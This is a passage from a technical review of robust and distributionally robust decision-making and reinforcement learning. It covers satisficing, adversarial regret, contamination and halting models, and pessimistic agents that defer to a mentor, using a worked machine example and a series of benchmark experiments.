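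Under these assumptions, a decision's worst-case cost is a concave function of the radius. The satisficing guarantee is a straight line that starts at the target and never falls below this curve, and the planner chooses the decision that allows the flattest line. At the optimum, the line touches the curve at some radius. If another decision had a lower worst-case cost at that radius, moving slightly towards it would allow a flatter line. The satisficing decision must therefore be the robust choice at that radius.

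The theorem doesn't cover MDPs directly, since a policy's value isn't generally concave in the policy, but its conclusion still holds for the machine. With a target of 90, the operator chooses Fast in four steps out of seven. If U allows q up to about 0.0025, Fast, Slow and every mixture of the two have a worst-case value of 80, so they are all robust policies for that set, and the target only determines which one is chosen.

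Kurtz and van Parys give two examples to show that the assumptions matter. In the first example, three decisions have worst-case costs of 2r, 1 + r and about 0.5 + 1.77r at radius r. With a target cost of 0.5, the second decision fails because its cost is already 1 at r = 0. The first decision needs a slope of 2 and the third needs 1.77, so the third is the satisficing choice. Yet at every radius, one of the other two has a lower worst-case cost. The example depends on the planner being unable to choose anything between the listed decisions. A decision halfway between the first two would have a worst-case cost of 0.5 + 1.12r, which is lower than the third's at every positive radius.

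In the second example, the cost is (x − 1)² + p, with a nominal p of 0 and a target of 1/4. The worst-case cost rises by 1 per unit of radius for any x. Every x between 0.5 and 1.5 is therefore an optimal satisficing decision, but only x = 1 is robust. The cost is linear in p, not strictly concave, and a planner who uses only the satisficing criterion may pick a decision that is worse than x = 1 for every p.

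The criticism concerns which decisions satisficing can find. The guarantee is still useful because it holds at every distance from the reference model, while the ordinary robust guarantee holds only inside the set. But satisficing is feasible only if the best worst-case loss grows at most linearly with the radius; otherwise no finite slope exists. Kurtz and van Parys show that this condition fails when a planner places a service hub to minimise the expected squared distance to customers who could be arbitrarily far away.

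### Staying close to the best robust policy at every radius

Their alternative is to compare a decision with the best robust decision for each radius. The adversarial regret at radius r is

A(x, r) = [worst-case cost of x at radius r] − [lowest worst-case cost of any decision at radius r]

The planner then minimises α subject to A(x, r) ≤ α · φ(r) for every radius under consideration. If φ is 1, α bounds the gap in absolute terms. If φ(r) is the lowest worst-case cost at r, α bounds the gap as a percentage of that cost. In one statistical estimation problem with an unknown noise level, the percentage version recovers a classical result of Lepskii's, in which the estimate's error bound is at most about twice what it would be if the noise level were known.

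Suppose the machine's nominal q is 0 and the radius is large enough to allow any q. Running Fast can fall 79 short of the best robust value, and running Slow 20 short. The operator can reduce the largest gap to 16.0 by tossing a weighted coin once, then running Fast forever with probability 0.20 and Slow forever otherwise. The 16.0 is an average over the coin toss. One time in five, the operator runs Fast and loses almost everything if q is near 1.

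Ordinary regret compares a decision with the best decision for each parameter, including favourable ones. In the hub example, Kurtz and van Parys find that minimising the largest ordinary regret gives a location with higher adversarial regret than the nominal one at every radius. By construction, their method can't choose a decision that another decision beats at every radius.

They tested it on a knapsack problem with 50 items of uncertain cost, using five problem instances and five data sets of 5,000 observations for each type of data. With Gaussian costs, ordinary robust optimization gave its best trade-offs between average and worst-case cost when the sets were so small that they contained no test observations, so its formal guarantee covered none of the test data. The new method gave better trade-offs for most choices of φ, and tighter guarantees over nearly the whole range of the test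 data.

With heavy-tailed costs, versions that let the gap grow quickly with the radius had nearly the best averages but higher worst-case costs than most of the other methods. The method took about six seconds on Gaussian data, while most of the others took about one. It currently covers only one-stage problems with uncertainty in the objective, so nobody has tested it on an MDP. It also doesn't guarantee a small α, since a problem may have no decision that does well at every radius.

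### Calibrating the distance with data

A slope per unit of distance helps a planner only if the planner knows how large a typical error is. In *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026) use conformal prediction to set the unit from past forecast errors. They choose a score that measures how far an outcome is from its forecast, and compute it on data that the forecaster didn't train on. With 99 such scores, the next score will be no larger than the 95th smallest with probability at least 95 percent. This guarantee holds for any forecaster if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information.

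In Zhao and colleagues' version of satisficing, the cost may exceed the target by at most k times the score, and the planner minimises k. If η is the score's 95 percent threshold, the cost exceeds the target by at most kη with probability at least 95 percent. For uncertainty in the objective alone, and under convexity conditions, they show that each target corresponds to a reliability level for ordinary robust optimization over a conformal set, and that the smallest k is the rate at which the worst-case cost rises as that set widens. They use this equivalence, which Kurtz and van Parys criticise, to translate between targets and reliability levels.

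On a knapsack benchmark, the conformal methods earned 23.2 to 97.7 percent more than two robust methods that built their sets by grouping similar cases. Exchangeability is the assumption most likely to fail when the true model lies outside the set, for example when the scores come from a test bench but the machine runs in a dusty factory.

### Charging for models outside the set

Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2021), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, start from axioms about rational choice. The decision maker has a set Q of structured models, which have some scientific or practical motivation, but suspects that none is correct. All other probability distributions are unstructured models, and the decision maker considers them too, at a cost. An option f, with utility u(f), has the rating

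W(f) = min over p of { E_p[u(f)] + min over m in Q of c(p, m) }

Here p ranges over all distributions, and c(p, m) is zero only if p equals m. An imagined opponent may choose any distribution, but the penalty rises with that distribution's distance from Q, so implausible distributions have less influence on the rating.

Since W(f) is a minimum over all p, it is no larger than the term for the true distribution p*. Rearranging gives

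E_p*[u(f)] ≥ W(f) − [cost of p*]

This is the same as the globalized guarantee. If the penalty is θ times the L1 distance to Q, then W(f) is the guaranteed value at zero distance, and the guarantee falls by θ for each unit of distance.

At one extreme, the penalty is infinite for every distribution outside Q, so the opponent must stay inside Q and the criterion becomes the ordinary worst case over Q. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this attitude misspecification neutral, because the decision maker trusts the models whenever they all agree on which of two options is better. By this definition, an ordinary robust planner worries about which model in the set is right, but not about whether all of them are wrong. At the other extreme, the penalty falls to zero everywhere, so Q has no influence and an option is worth only its worst conceivable outcome.

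The most convenient cost is a multiple λ of the relative entropy, or KL divergence, from p to m. The rating then simplifies to

W(f) = min over m in Q of −λ log E_m[ exp(−u(f)/λ) ]

Suppose that Fast yields 100 if the machine survives a single run and 0 if it breaks, while Slow yields 80 for certain. The table gives the rating of Fast when Q contains a single model:

| λ | Model gives a breakdown probability 0.001 | Model rules out a breakdown |
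|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 99.9 | 100 |
| 100 | 99.8 | 100 |
| 10 | 68.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 100 |
| Near 0 | Near 0 | 100 |

If the model includes the breakdown, a decision maker with λ below about 12 prefers Slow. If it doesn't, lowering λ doesn't change the rating of Fast, because the KL divergence to any distribution with a breakdown is infinite. As λ goes to zero, the criterion approaches the worst outcome that has positive probability under some model in Q, which can be far better than the worst outcome that can actually happen. An L1 penalty with slope θ avoids this. Under the model without the breakdown, the rating of Fast is then 100 or 2θ, whichever is smaller, so a decision maker with θ below 40 chooses Slow.

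### Severe traps and steep slopes

All these methods limit loss relative to a chosen distance or benchmark, but they can't make a harmful transition less harmful. If breaking the machine also incurs a one-off penalty C, the smallest slope for a target of 90 rises from 1,980 to 1,980 + 24.75C, even when the operator knows that Slow is safe. For C = 10,000, the slope is about 249,500, so the guarantee falls from 90 to about −160 at a distance of 0.001, which corresponds to a breakdown probability of 0.0005.

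The operator can cap the slope instead. With a nominal q of 0, C = 10,000 and θ = 2,000, the highest promise is 80.08, so the operator runs the machine Slow almost all the time. This is sensible, but it depends on having a safe action. If Slow might break the machine with the same probability as Fast, no policy can keep a promise above about −8,760 at that slope.

Adversarial regret doesn't help in that case either, because Fast is the best robust policy at every radius. Its adversarial regret is therefore always zero, even though its value can fall below −9,000. A planner could make the slope look gentle by choosing a distance that gives the fatal transition a very large weight, but would first have to know which transition is fatal.

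## Adding unseen irreversible outcomes to the model

A planner that does not know which transitions are fatal can still allow for a fatal transition missing from its model. The simplest method is to add a possible fatal outcome to every action. Other methods add one only to actions with too few records, or let the agent ask someone who knows the system. All of these methods still make assumptions about the true model, some easier to meet than others.

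### A leak behind every action

A contamination set allows every transition to go anywhere with probability up to c:

U(s,a) = { (1 − c)·P̂(·|s,a) + c·p : p any distribution over the states }

*Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) traces the idea to robust statistics in the 1960s and recommends it for systems exposed to random disturbances, attacks and outliers. *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it because planners rarely know the exact form of their uncertainty.

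Nature does the most damage by sending its whole share to the worst state, so the robust Bellman equation becomes

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ(1 − c) Σ P̂(s'|s,a) v(s') + γc · min v ]

If the worst state is absorbing and gives zero reward, min v is 0 and the last term vanishes, leaving the ordinary Bellman equation with discount factor γ(1 − c). *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality* (2024) derives this for models with such a "fail state". *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) proves that even without a fail state, the best policy is still the one for the smaller discount factor. The last term is the same for every action in every state, so it doesn't affect how actions rank. The paper presents this as a sign that contamination sets have limited use.

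The machine shows the limitation. The table gives worst-case values at γ = 0.99 for Slow and for two nominal models of Fast, one without breakdowns and one with a breakdown probability of 0.004:

| Leak c | Fast, no breakdown listed | Fast, breakdown listed at 0.004 | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 71.6 | 80 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 | 66.9 | 72.8 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 | 42.0 | 40.2 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 | 8.9 | 7.3 |

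Suppose the nominal model lists no breakdown, but Fast actually breaks the machine with probability 0.01. With c = 0.01 the true model is in the set, and the operator earns exactly the promised 50.3. Without the leak, the operator would be promised 100 and earn about half of it. But the same leak applies to Slow, which loses the same fraction of its value, so Fast ranks first at every c. The operator therefore still runs the machine Fast and has a regret of about 30.

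Adding a leak can even make the choice worse. If the operator knows that Fast breaks the machine with probability 0.004, Slow scores higher without a leak. Once c passes about 0.006, Fast scores higher, because a planner who expects to lose everything soon has less to lose from a known danger. If the leak does not exist, the operator loses 8.4 by having included it.

A planner can avoid this by choosing a separate c for each action. If c = 0 for Slow, a large enough leak for Fast makes the operator switch to Slow, as in the earlier machine examples, but setting c = 0 requires knowing that Slow is safe. *On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead restricts the leak to neighbouring states, on the premise that transitions infeasible in the nominal model will probably stay infeasible. This makes the planner less pessimistic, but if the nominal model never leads from Working to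 Broken, it also removes the danger the leak was meant to represent.

The guarantee still needs the truth to be in the set, and for a contamination set that means

P*(s'|s,a) ≥ (1 − c)·P̂(s'|s,a) for every s'

The set therefore covers outcomes that the nominal model leaves out, up to a total probability of c, but it fails when the nominal model includes an outcome that cannot happen. Suppose the nominal model says that a mechanic repairs the broken machine with probability 0.01, but there is no mechanic. The set then excludes the true model for every c below 1. KL balls have the opposite weakness. They can contain the true model in the mechanic example, but they exclude any model with a breakdown that the nominal model omits.

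A total-variation ball of radius c covers both kinds of error. It contains the contamination set, so its worst case is at least as bad and it is at least as conservative. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) notes the inclusion but concludes that the ball is less conservative.

### When the worst state has never been seen

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, by Lu, Zhong and colleagues, studies a separate difficulty with total-variation balls. It points out that earlier work on the data requirements of these sets defined them to keep every kernel within the support of the nominal model, so the problem of unseen states did not arise. Without that restriction, nature may move probability ρ, the radius of the ball, to the worst state in the entire state space. The value of familiar states then depends on how well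 the agent would act in states it has never visited.

In the hard example mentioned earlier, the nominal system never leaves a good state, so the agent never visits the bad state while practising. The reward is 1 per step in the good state and 0 in the bad state. In the bad state, one of two actions returns the system to the good state with probability p and the other with a smaller probability q, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The agent practises for K episodes of three steps.

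In the worst case, the system falls into the bad state after the first step with probability ρ, and choosing the wrong action there lowers the value by p − q. Practice gives no information about that choice, so in at least one of the two possible problems the agent is wrong at least half the time. Its regret, measured in robust value, is therefore at least ρ(p − q)K/2, whatever the algorithm. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes of H steps, where the regret grows in proportion to ρHK. Letting the nominal system reach the bad state with a tiny probability such as 2^(−H) doesn't help much, because for H = 30 one visit would take about a billion tries.

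The difficulty disappears if the lowest robust value of any state is zero. This holds, for example, when there are fail states that give no reward and that the system cannot leave. Any probability that nature moves to the worst state then adds nothing to the value, regardless of what the agent does there. The remaining fraction, 1 − ρ, stays on states that the nominal model can reach, though nature may shift it towards the worse ones. The agent can estimate all of this from ordinary practice.

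Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best robust value, using an amount of data of order

min(H, 1/ρ) · H²SA/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, for S states and A actions. A larger radius reduces the amount, because the robust values of two states can differ by at most (1 − (1 − ρ)^H)/ρ. That is also the expected total reward of a machine that breaks with probability ρ per step. For H = 1,000 and ρ = 0.01, the bound is a tenth of what it would be without robustness. Their application is a warehouse in which unfilled orders beyond a threshold trigger an absorbing emergency state. They also list follow-up work from 2024 and 2025 that covers other ambiguity sets, very large state spaces and games with several players.

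A planner can add an artificial fail state to any model. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no state is worth less than 0, so a fail state worth 0 can represent every unlisted outcome, as long as their combined probability is within the radius. If a breakdown also carries a penalty of 10,000, 0 is no longer the worst value and the fail state must include that penalty. But the radius still applies equally to Fast and Slow, so an operator whose nominal model includes no breakdown keeps running the machine Fast.

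### Halting where the records run out

The danger can change the planner's choice only if it depends on how much the planner knows about each action. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) introduces this dependence for agents that learn only from existing records. The method fits a model P̂ to the records and marks a state-action pair as known if P̂ is guaranteed to be within total-variation distance α of the true model there. In the planning model, every unknown pair leads directly to an absorbing state called HALT, which gives the lowest possible reward forever. In effect, the leak is 1 for unknown pairs and 0 for known ones.

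In the earlier example of two fast settings, the robust planner picked the second because nobody had listed its breakdown. If only the first setting has good records, the halting model gives the second a value of 1, the reward for a single step before HALT. The planner then picks the first setting and earns 96 instead of 50.3.

Kidambi and colleagues allow negative rewards and an uncertain starting state. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a known start, their Theorem 1 reduces to two inequalities that hold for every policy:

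V(π, P*) ≥ V(π, P_halt) − γα/(1 − γ)²

V(π, P_halt) ≥ V(π, P*) − γα/(1 − γ)² − E[γ^T]/(1 − γ)

P_halt is the halting model, and T is the first time the policy takes an unknown action in the true environment. The error term comes from the classical simulation lemma with an L1 distance of 2α. The proof first derives the tighter bound Loss(2α) and then loosens it, so Loss(2α) can replace the error term.

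The first inequality makes the planned value a nearly safe promise, because halting is never better than what really happens after an unknown action. The second limits what this caution can cost. Applying it to the best policy in the true environment gives

regret ≤ 2·Loss(2α) + E[γ^T]/(1 − γ)

where T is now the time at which the best policy would reach unknown territory. More records of the same kind reduce α but may leave the last term unchanged. At γ = 0.99 that term is 100 if the best policy starts with an unknown action, 36.6 if it takes one after 100 steps, and 0.7 after 500. E[γ^T] is also at most the number of discounted visits to unknown pairs, the weight that governs the location of model errors, but it counts only the first visit. A policy that enters unknown territory and stays there therefore has a much better bound than its visit count suggests.

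In general, no method that learns from records alone can do much better than the upper bound of Kidambi and colleagues. They construct a corridor with a reward at the far end, and for most of its length the records don't show which actions lead forward. When the best policy seldom visits unknown pairs, the loss in this corridor matches the bound to within a logarithmic factor.

The guarantee fails if the method marks a pair as known when the model is wrong about it. The theorem doesn't cover this case, but its proof does with one change. The true system and the halting model can run side by side, as before, until the policy first uses a wrongly marked pair, at some time T_w. After that the promise may be wrong about all the reward still to come, so the first inequality loses a further

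γE[γ^(T_w)]/(1 − γ)

If the policy uses the pair at once, this is 99, which leaves no useful guarantee. Suppose the second fast setting has a long clean record from a test bench, and the method marks it as known with α = 0.001. Its value in the halting model is then 100, and the guarantee is at least 91.0 after subtracting Loss(0.002). In the factory it earns 50.3. The calculation doesn't include HALT for this setting because the method treats it as known.

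The probability of a wrong mark depends on the detector. For finitely many states, Kidambi and colleagues derive a detector from the number of visits, but their accuracy bound contains 1/p_min, where p_min is the smallest positive transition probability. At a given accuracy, reducing p_min from 0.01 to 0.0001 multiplies the required data by about 10,000. The planner must also know a lower limit on p_min in advance, much as a planner needs a lower limit on the probability of a breakdown to rule one out from a log that contains none.

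In their experiments, they trained four neural networks on the same records and marked a pair as unknown when the networks' predictions differed by more than a tuned threshold. But the networks can agree on a wrong prediction. If the records contain no breakdowns, for example, all four may predict that the machine cannot break.

The detector worked well on simulated walking robots. The value in the halting model never rose far above the real return, while planning in the same kind of learned model without HALT often made the policy worse after a few hundred updates. The method's performance depended heavily on the coverage of the records. Its average return for a four-legged robot was 3,663 with records from a partly trained controller, but 1,001 with records of random actions. The records and the tests came from the same simulators, so these results don't show how well the detector works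 on a changed system.

Later work keeps the construction but draws the boundary of the known set differently. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a performance guarantee for a version that also learns the rewards and uses a known set easier to construct. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cuts off simulated paths when they enter regions it flags as unreliable, which amounts to planning with a halting state with reward 0.

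### A pessimist with a mentor

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar may never find a good policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) combines pessimism with a mentor who can choose actions on the agent's behalf. The agent starts with a prior over a countable class of world-models, which may depend on the whole history, and updates it by Bayes' rule. At each step, it adds models in decreasing order of posterior probability until their total probability exceeds β. These models form an ambiguity set that changes with the evidence, and the agent finds the robust policy, which has the best worst case over that set.

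The agent also draws a random world-model and a random model of the mentor from its beliefs. It hands the decision to the mentor if the mentor's value in that draw exceeds the agent's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case value is zero. With probability 1, the value of the agent's policy is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, and the probability that the agent asks the mentor goes to zero.

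The safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened and that is simple enough for the models in the class to recognise. With at least the following probability, the agent never makes E happen for the first time, at any point in its life, unless the mentor chooses the action:

1 − (1 − β)/w(μ_E)

Here μ is the true environment, and μ_E, with prior weight w(μ_E), is a copy that behaves identically until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. Nobody has to describe E to the agent, or even think of it, but β must be very close to 1. If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, 99 percent safety requires 1 − β to be at most 0.00000001.

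The proof works only if μ_E, the doomed copy of μ, stays in the agent's set. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make the same predictions, so the ratio of their weights never changes. The weight of the true model can fall by chance, but the probability that it ever falls to 1/k of its starting value is at most 1/k. If β is large enough, μ_E will therefore probably stay in the set forever. While μ_E is in the set, any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

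Both halves of this argument assume that μ is in the class. The doomed copy is a copy of the true model, and the limit on how far a weight can fall holds only for the true model. If every model is wrong, the evidence may reduce the weights of any particular model and its doomed copy to zero.

A different prior would make the safety result less dependent on the true model being in the class. Suppose the prior draws a world-model and then, with probability 1 percent, dooms it. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the doomed models from the originals, so together the doomed models keep at least 1 percent of the belief even if the whole class is wrong. An agent with β above 0.99 then always has a doomed model in its set and never causes E itself, provided some model gives the observed history a positive probability. Spreading the 1 percent over many events gives each a smaller share and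 requires a larger β. The performance results would still require the true model to be in the class, because they rely on the surviving models converging to it.

The theorem protects against new actions but not against unlucky outcomes of familiar ones. Suppose the mentor has already run the machine Fast, and let E be the event that a breakdown is on record. The agent may then run the machine Fast. If the machine breaks, every action has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent hands control to the mentor. This satisfies the theorem even though the handover comes after the breakdown.

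Cohen and Hutter give no rates for how quickly the agent's performance approaches the mentor's, and their agent is practical to compute only for very simple model classes. They argue that a class containing all computable environments makes the assumption about μ harmless. But the safety theorem uses classes with limits on computing time and memory, so the true environment must also respect those limits.

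### Relying on similar situations

The algorithms of Plaut, Zhu and Russell need no model of the environment. Their impossibility result, described earlier, applies to agents that ask too few questions of a mentor whose policy may be arbitrarily complicated. Their positive results assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with finite complexity d. One measure of complexity is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible combination of answers. When d is the VC dimension, the results also assume that the situations the agent encounters are not too heavily concentrated in any small region.

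The other assumption, local generalization, limits the risk of applying the mentor's action from one situation in another. If the mentor takes action a' in situation x', then taking a' in situation x, rather than the mentor's own action there, lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between x and x'. The agent does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to situations it has asked about.

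A standard learning algorithm predicts the mentor's action and limits the number of mistakes. The agent follows the prediction only if the mentor has recommended the same action in a nearby situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. This limits the harm from each mistake. Over T steps, with situations described by n numbers, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe falls short of the mentor's by order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the agent asks on the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions, ignoring constants and logarithms.

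For a million steps and n = 1, these expressions are 0.01 and 100,000. For n = 10 they are about 0.52 and 720,000, so the guarantee becomes weak even with a modest number of measurements. Unlike the result of Cohen and Hutter, the guarantee gives rates, and it covers accidental breakdowns as well as new actions. It is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may be just as reckless.

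Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether one algorithm could both avoid catastrophe and earn reward in an MDP with irreversible transitions. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues answered yes in 2025, proving that any algorithm that avoids catastrophe in every problem of this kind also earns nearly as much as the mentor in such MDPs, even with infinitely many states. The average regret per step and the rate at which the agent asks the mentor for help both go to zero. Their regret compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then follows a separate path, so an agent that falls into a trap doesn't count as successful.

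They contrast this with a 2019 result by Kosoy, which requires a finite list of hypotheses that includes the truth. Kosoy's agent can do better than its mentor if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one.

Local generalization replaces the Bayesian agent's assumption that the true model is in its model class, and it can fail in a similar way. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray, where the risk might jump at a diameter of 3 millimetres. A description that uses only the diameter would then place two cases with very different risks close together. They reply that a better description would place the cases far apart, and that the agent needs only a way to measure distance in that description.

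But someone has to supply that measure. Suppose a mentor approves Fast for a machine on a clean bench, and the agent's sensors don't register dust. The measure then puts a machine in a dusty factory at distance zero from the first, even though Fast is much more likely to break it. No finite L satisfies the assumption, and the agent runs the second machine on Fast without asking.

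## Experiments that push robust policies past their training range

Simulators let experimenters vary conditions that an agent's sensors miss, such as dust. They train a policy at one setting of a physical parameter, run it at other settings and plot its return against the change. Papers on robust reinforcement learning, which learns robust policies from data, often include such a sweep. The robust policies mostly lose less return than ordinary ones. It is harder to tell whether the tests leave the ambiguity set, because the set limits transition probabilities and the sweep usually changes something else, such as a physical parameter.

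### A coin game and a frozen lake

The tests in *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* are small enough that the test models can be compared directly with the ambiguity set. In one, a gambler bets on coin flips until the balance reaches 0 or 100 dollars. The nominal coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and the robust policy allows for a chi-square distance of up to 0.2 or a total-variation distance of up to 0.4. Over 1,000 games per setting, the ordinary policy's success rate falls drastically as the coin gets worse, while the robust policy does consistently better.

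A short calculation suggests why. The chi-square distance from the nominal coin to one with heads probability p is (0.6 − p)²/0.24, so the set ends at about p = 0.38. If there is no discounting, the surest way to reach 100 dollars with a favourable coin is to bet one dollar at a time. With an unfavourable coin it is to bet boldly, so a gambler who plans for p = 0.38 does that. From a balance of 50 dollars, the chances of success are:

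| Probability of heads | One dollar at a time | All 50 dollars at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | Over 99.9% | 60% |
| 0.52 | 98% | 52% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.48 | 2% | 48% |
| 0.40 | Under 0.1% | 40% |
| 0.30 (outside the set) | Under 0.1% | 30% |

Betting one dollar at a time gives the same random walk between 0 and 100 as in the earlier example. Its outcome changes from near-certain success to near-certain ruin, an absorbing state, over an L1 distance of only 0.08, well inside the set. The bold policy declines at the same steady rate on both sides of the set's edge. The two policies' curves cross at 0.5, so the bold policy does worse on the nominal coin.

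The other game is FrozenLake, a grid with holes in which the agent sometimes slips sideways. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.4 in training and 0.2 in the tests. The tests also replace its action with a random one with probability ρ. The robust policy again does consistently better than the ordinary one. If the two sideways moves are equally likely, as in the standard game, the test model's L1 distance from the nominal model is 0.4 − 0.1ρ for ρ up to two thirds, so more random actions bring the two models slightly closer over that range.

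All of these tests lie inside the total-variation set, whose radius is 0.7. But random actions sometimes move the agent backwards, which never happens in the nominal model. This makes the chi-square distance infinite, so the same tests lie outside the chi-square set at any radius. The robust policy keeps its lead with either set.

In the paper's FrozenLake experiments, which tested total-variation radii from 0.1 to 1.6, a radius of 1.2 gave the best success rate at every tested level of random actions. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so the code probably uses the full L1 distance. If so, the best radius was about three times the radius needed to contain the test models.

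Panaganti and Kalathil (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Least Squares Policy Iteration with Provable Performance Guarantees*, ran wider sweeps with a spherical ambiguity set and a linear value function. On MountainCar, where a weak car has to climb a hill, the ordinary policy's performance fell quickly as the top speed moved away from its nominal 0.07, while the robust policy's performance changed much less. On CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, they varied gravity, pole length and push force. The robust policy beat the ordinary ones and roughly matched deep-learning methods that train on several models from the ambiguity set.

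On FrozenLake, every method took longer or often fell into the water once random actions were frequent. The plotted measure is the average time to reach the goal divided by the number of runs that reached it, so it doesn't show how much of the decline came from falls.

### Robots that can fall

A fall ends the episode in some simulated robot tasks and not in others. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data* (2022) covers both kinds. It trains a robust and an ordinary version of the same method on identical records from a nominal simulator, then changes the robot. Hopper is a one-legged robot whose episode ends if it falls, while Half-Cheetah is a running robot whose episode continues whatever happens. The paper gives these approximate returns:

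| Robot and change | Ordinary policy | Robust policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, foot-joint stiffness raised from 0 to 15 | 1,400 | 3,200 |
| Hopper, joint damping changed by 30% | 1,400 | 3,000 |
| Half-Cheetah, joint stiffness changed by over 50% | 4,300 | 5,500 |

On Hopper, the robust policy's return stays almost level at first and then declines gradually. When damping changes by 30 percent, it is nearly the same as on the unchanged robot. The ordinary policy earns less than half as much under that change, but about 78 percent as much on Half-Cheetah. This difference would be expected if falls caused the largest losses. But the tests changed different parameters by different amounts, and a return of 1,400 could come from an early fall or from slow hopping.

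The two versions performed similarly in the sweeps that changed Hopper's actuator range or thigh stiffness, or Half-Cheetah's joint damping or friction loss. The paper suggests that the records may not represent the effects of those parameters well enough.

The paper's theory assumes a fail state, such as a collapsed robot. The chosen radius was 0.5 for Hopper and CartPole, so in the worst case the system fails with probability 0.5 at every step. CartPole gives a reward of 1 per step, so its robust value at γ = 0.99 is at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.5), or about 2. Keeping the pole up for 500 steps gives a discounted value of about 99. A policy could therefore lose nearly all its value in the tests and still meet its guarantee, so the sweeps provide information about the policy but very little about the bound.

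More recent work gets a similar advantage without robust training. Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, take an agent that has already learned a policy and a model, and make it plan cautiously while it runs. The agent simulates several steps ahead, and after each step an opponent shifts the predicted state towards lower value, within a fixed radius.

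The experiments varied torso mass and friction on Hopper, and damping and gear ratio on Reacher, a robot arm that cannot fall. The robust agent's returns declined more slowly than the unmodified agent's in every test, including those that changed two parameters at once. Often the whole improvement came from planning against an opponent, but on Reacher, planning without one already helped considerably. Worst-case planning may matter most where a mistake cannot be undone, though two tasks are too few to establish this.

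Making the agent more cautious by increasing the radius at first improved Hopper's returns under changed torso mass. Returns held up between 0.045 and 0.075 and were worse at 0.12. The agent also had to stop simulating where its learned models disagreed, a rule that Herremans and colleagues took from the halting method of Kidambi and colleagues. Without this rule, it did worse than the unmodified agent on Reacher.

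### Benchmarks with a fixed range

Standard benchmarks could make such results easier to compare, but the main ones mostly test performance inside the training range. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) provides six robot tasks with two types of uncertainty set for both training and evaluation.

A training range may exclude even the nominal model. The protocol in *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) varies Hopper's torso mass from 0.1 to 3.0 but gives the standard robot's mass as 3.53. A policy trained on that range would therefore be outside its ambiguity set when run on the standard, unmodified robot.

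*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers over 60 tasks and can disturb the agent's observations, its actions or the environment's response. The disturbance can be present throughout or only at test time, so the benchmark could be used for the comparison needed here. In the published experiments, however, the robust methods were tested only on disturbances that were also present in training. One of them still did much worse when gravity and wind, or the robot's body shape, kept changing than when they were fixed.

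Only two standard methods, PPO and SAC, are tested on disturbances that were absent from training. Their returns on Half-Cheetah fall quickly as the noise grows, and faster than when training included the noise. The test has no robust methods, so the results don't show whether robust training would have slowed the fall.

### Return against distance on CartPole

Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025) run the sweep closest to a plot of return against distance in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*. They train policies on the nominal CartPole with total-variation radii of up to 0.6, then test them with random actions, a weaker push or a different pole length. Each episode lasts at most 500 steps, so the maximum return is 500.

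When 20 to 50 percent of actions were random, the robust policy earned about 15 to 30 percent more than the best ordinary baseline. When the push was 40 to 80 percent weaker, it earned 150 to 400, compared with 60 to 380 for the stronger baselines. Its return stayed near 500 for poles from a quarter to twice the nominal length, while the best baseline earned 330 to 480. The robust policy kept its lead over these baselines in all three sweeps, and the average returns did not collapse at any single point.

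At the far end of two of the sweeps, all actions are random or the push has no force, so the policy has no influence on the cart. Every policy then earns the same, and the curves must meet whether or not the policies were trained robustly.

CartPole has two actions and deterministic dynamics, so one can calculate how far random actions move the test model from the nominal one. A random action differs from the chosen one half the time, so a share ρ of random actions gives an L1 distance of ρ, or ρ/2 in total variation. Even fully random actions give a total variation distance of 0.5, which is inside the ball of radius 0.6 that Ghosh and colleagues used for this sweep. But their theory also requires every kernel in the ambiguity set to stay within the support of the nominal model. When the nominal model is deterministic, only the nominal kernel meets that requirement, so any nonzero share of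 random actions puts the test model outside the set.

A change in pole length is even harder to locate relative to the ambiguity set, because in a deterministic system any change puts the L1 distance at its maximum of 2. The policy earns nearly 500 throughout, even though a bound based on L1 distance guarantees nothing. Wasserstein distance would grow with the change in length, but the paper doesn't report it. None of the experiments described here measures how far each test model lies from the ambiguity set, so none shows the loss as a function of d.

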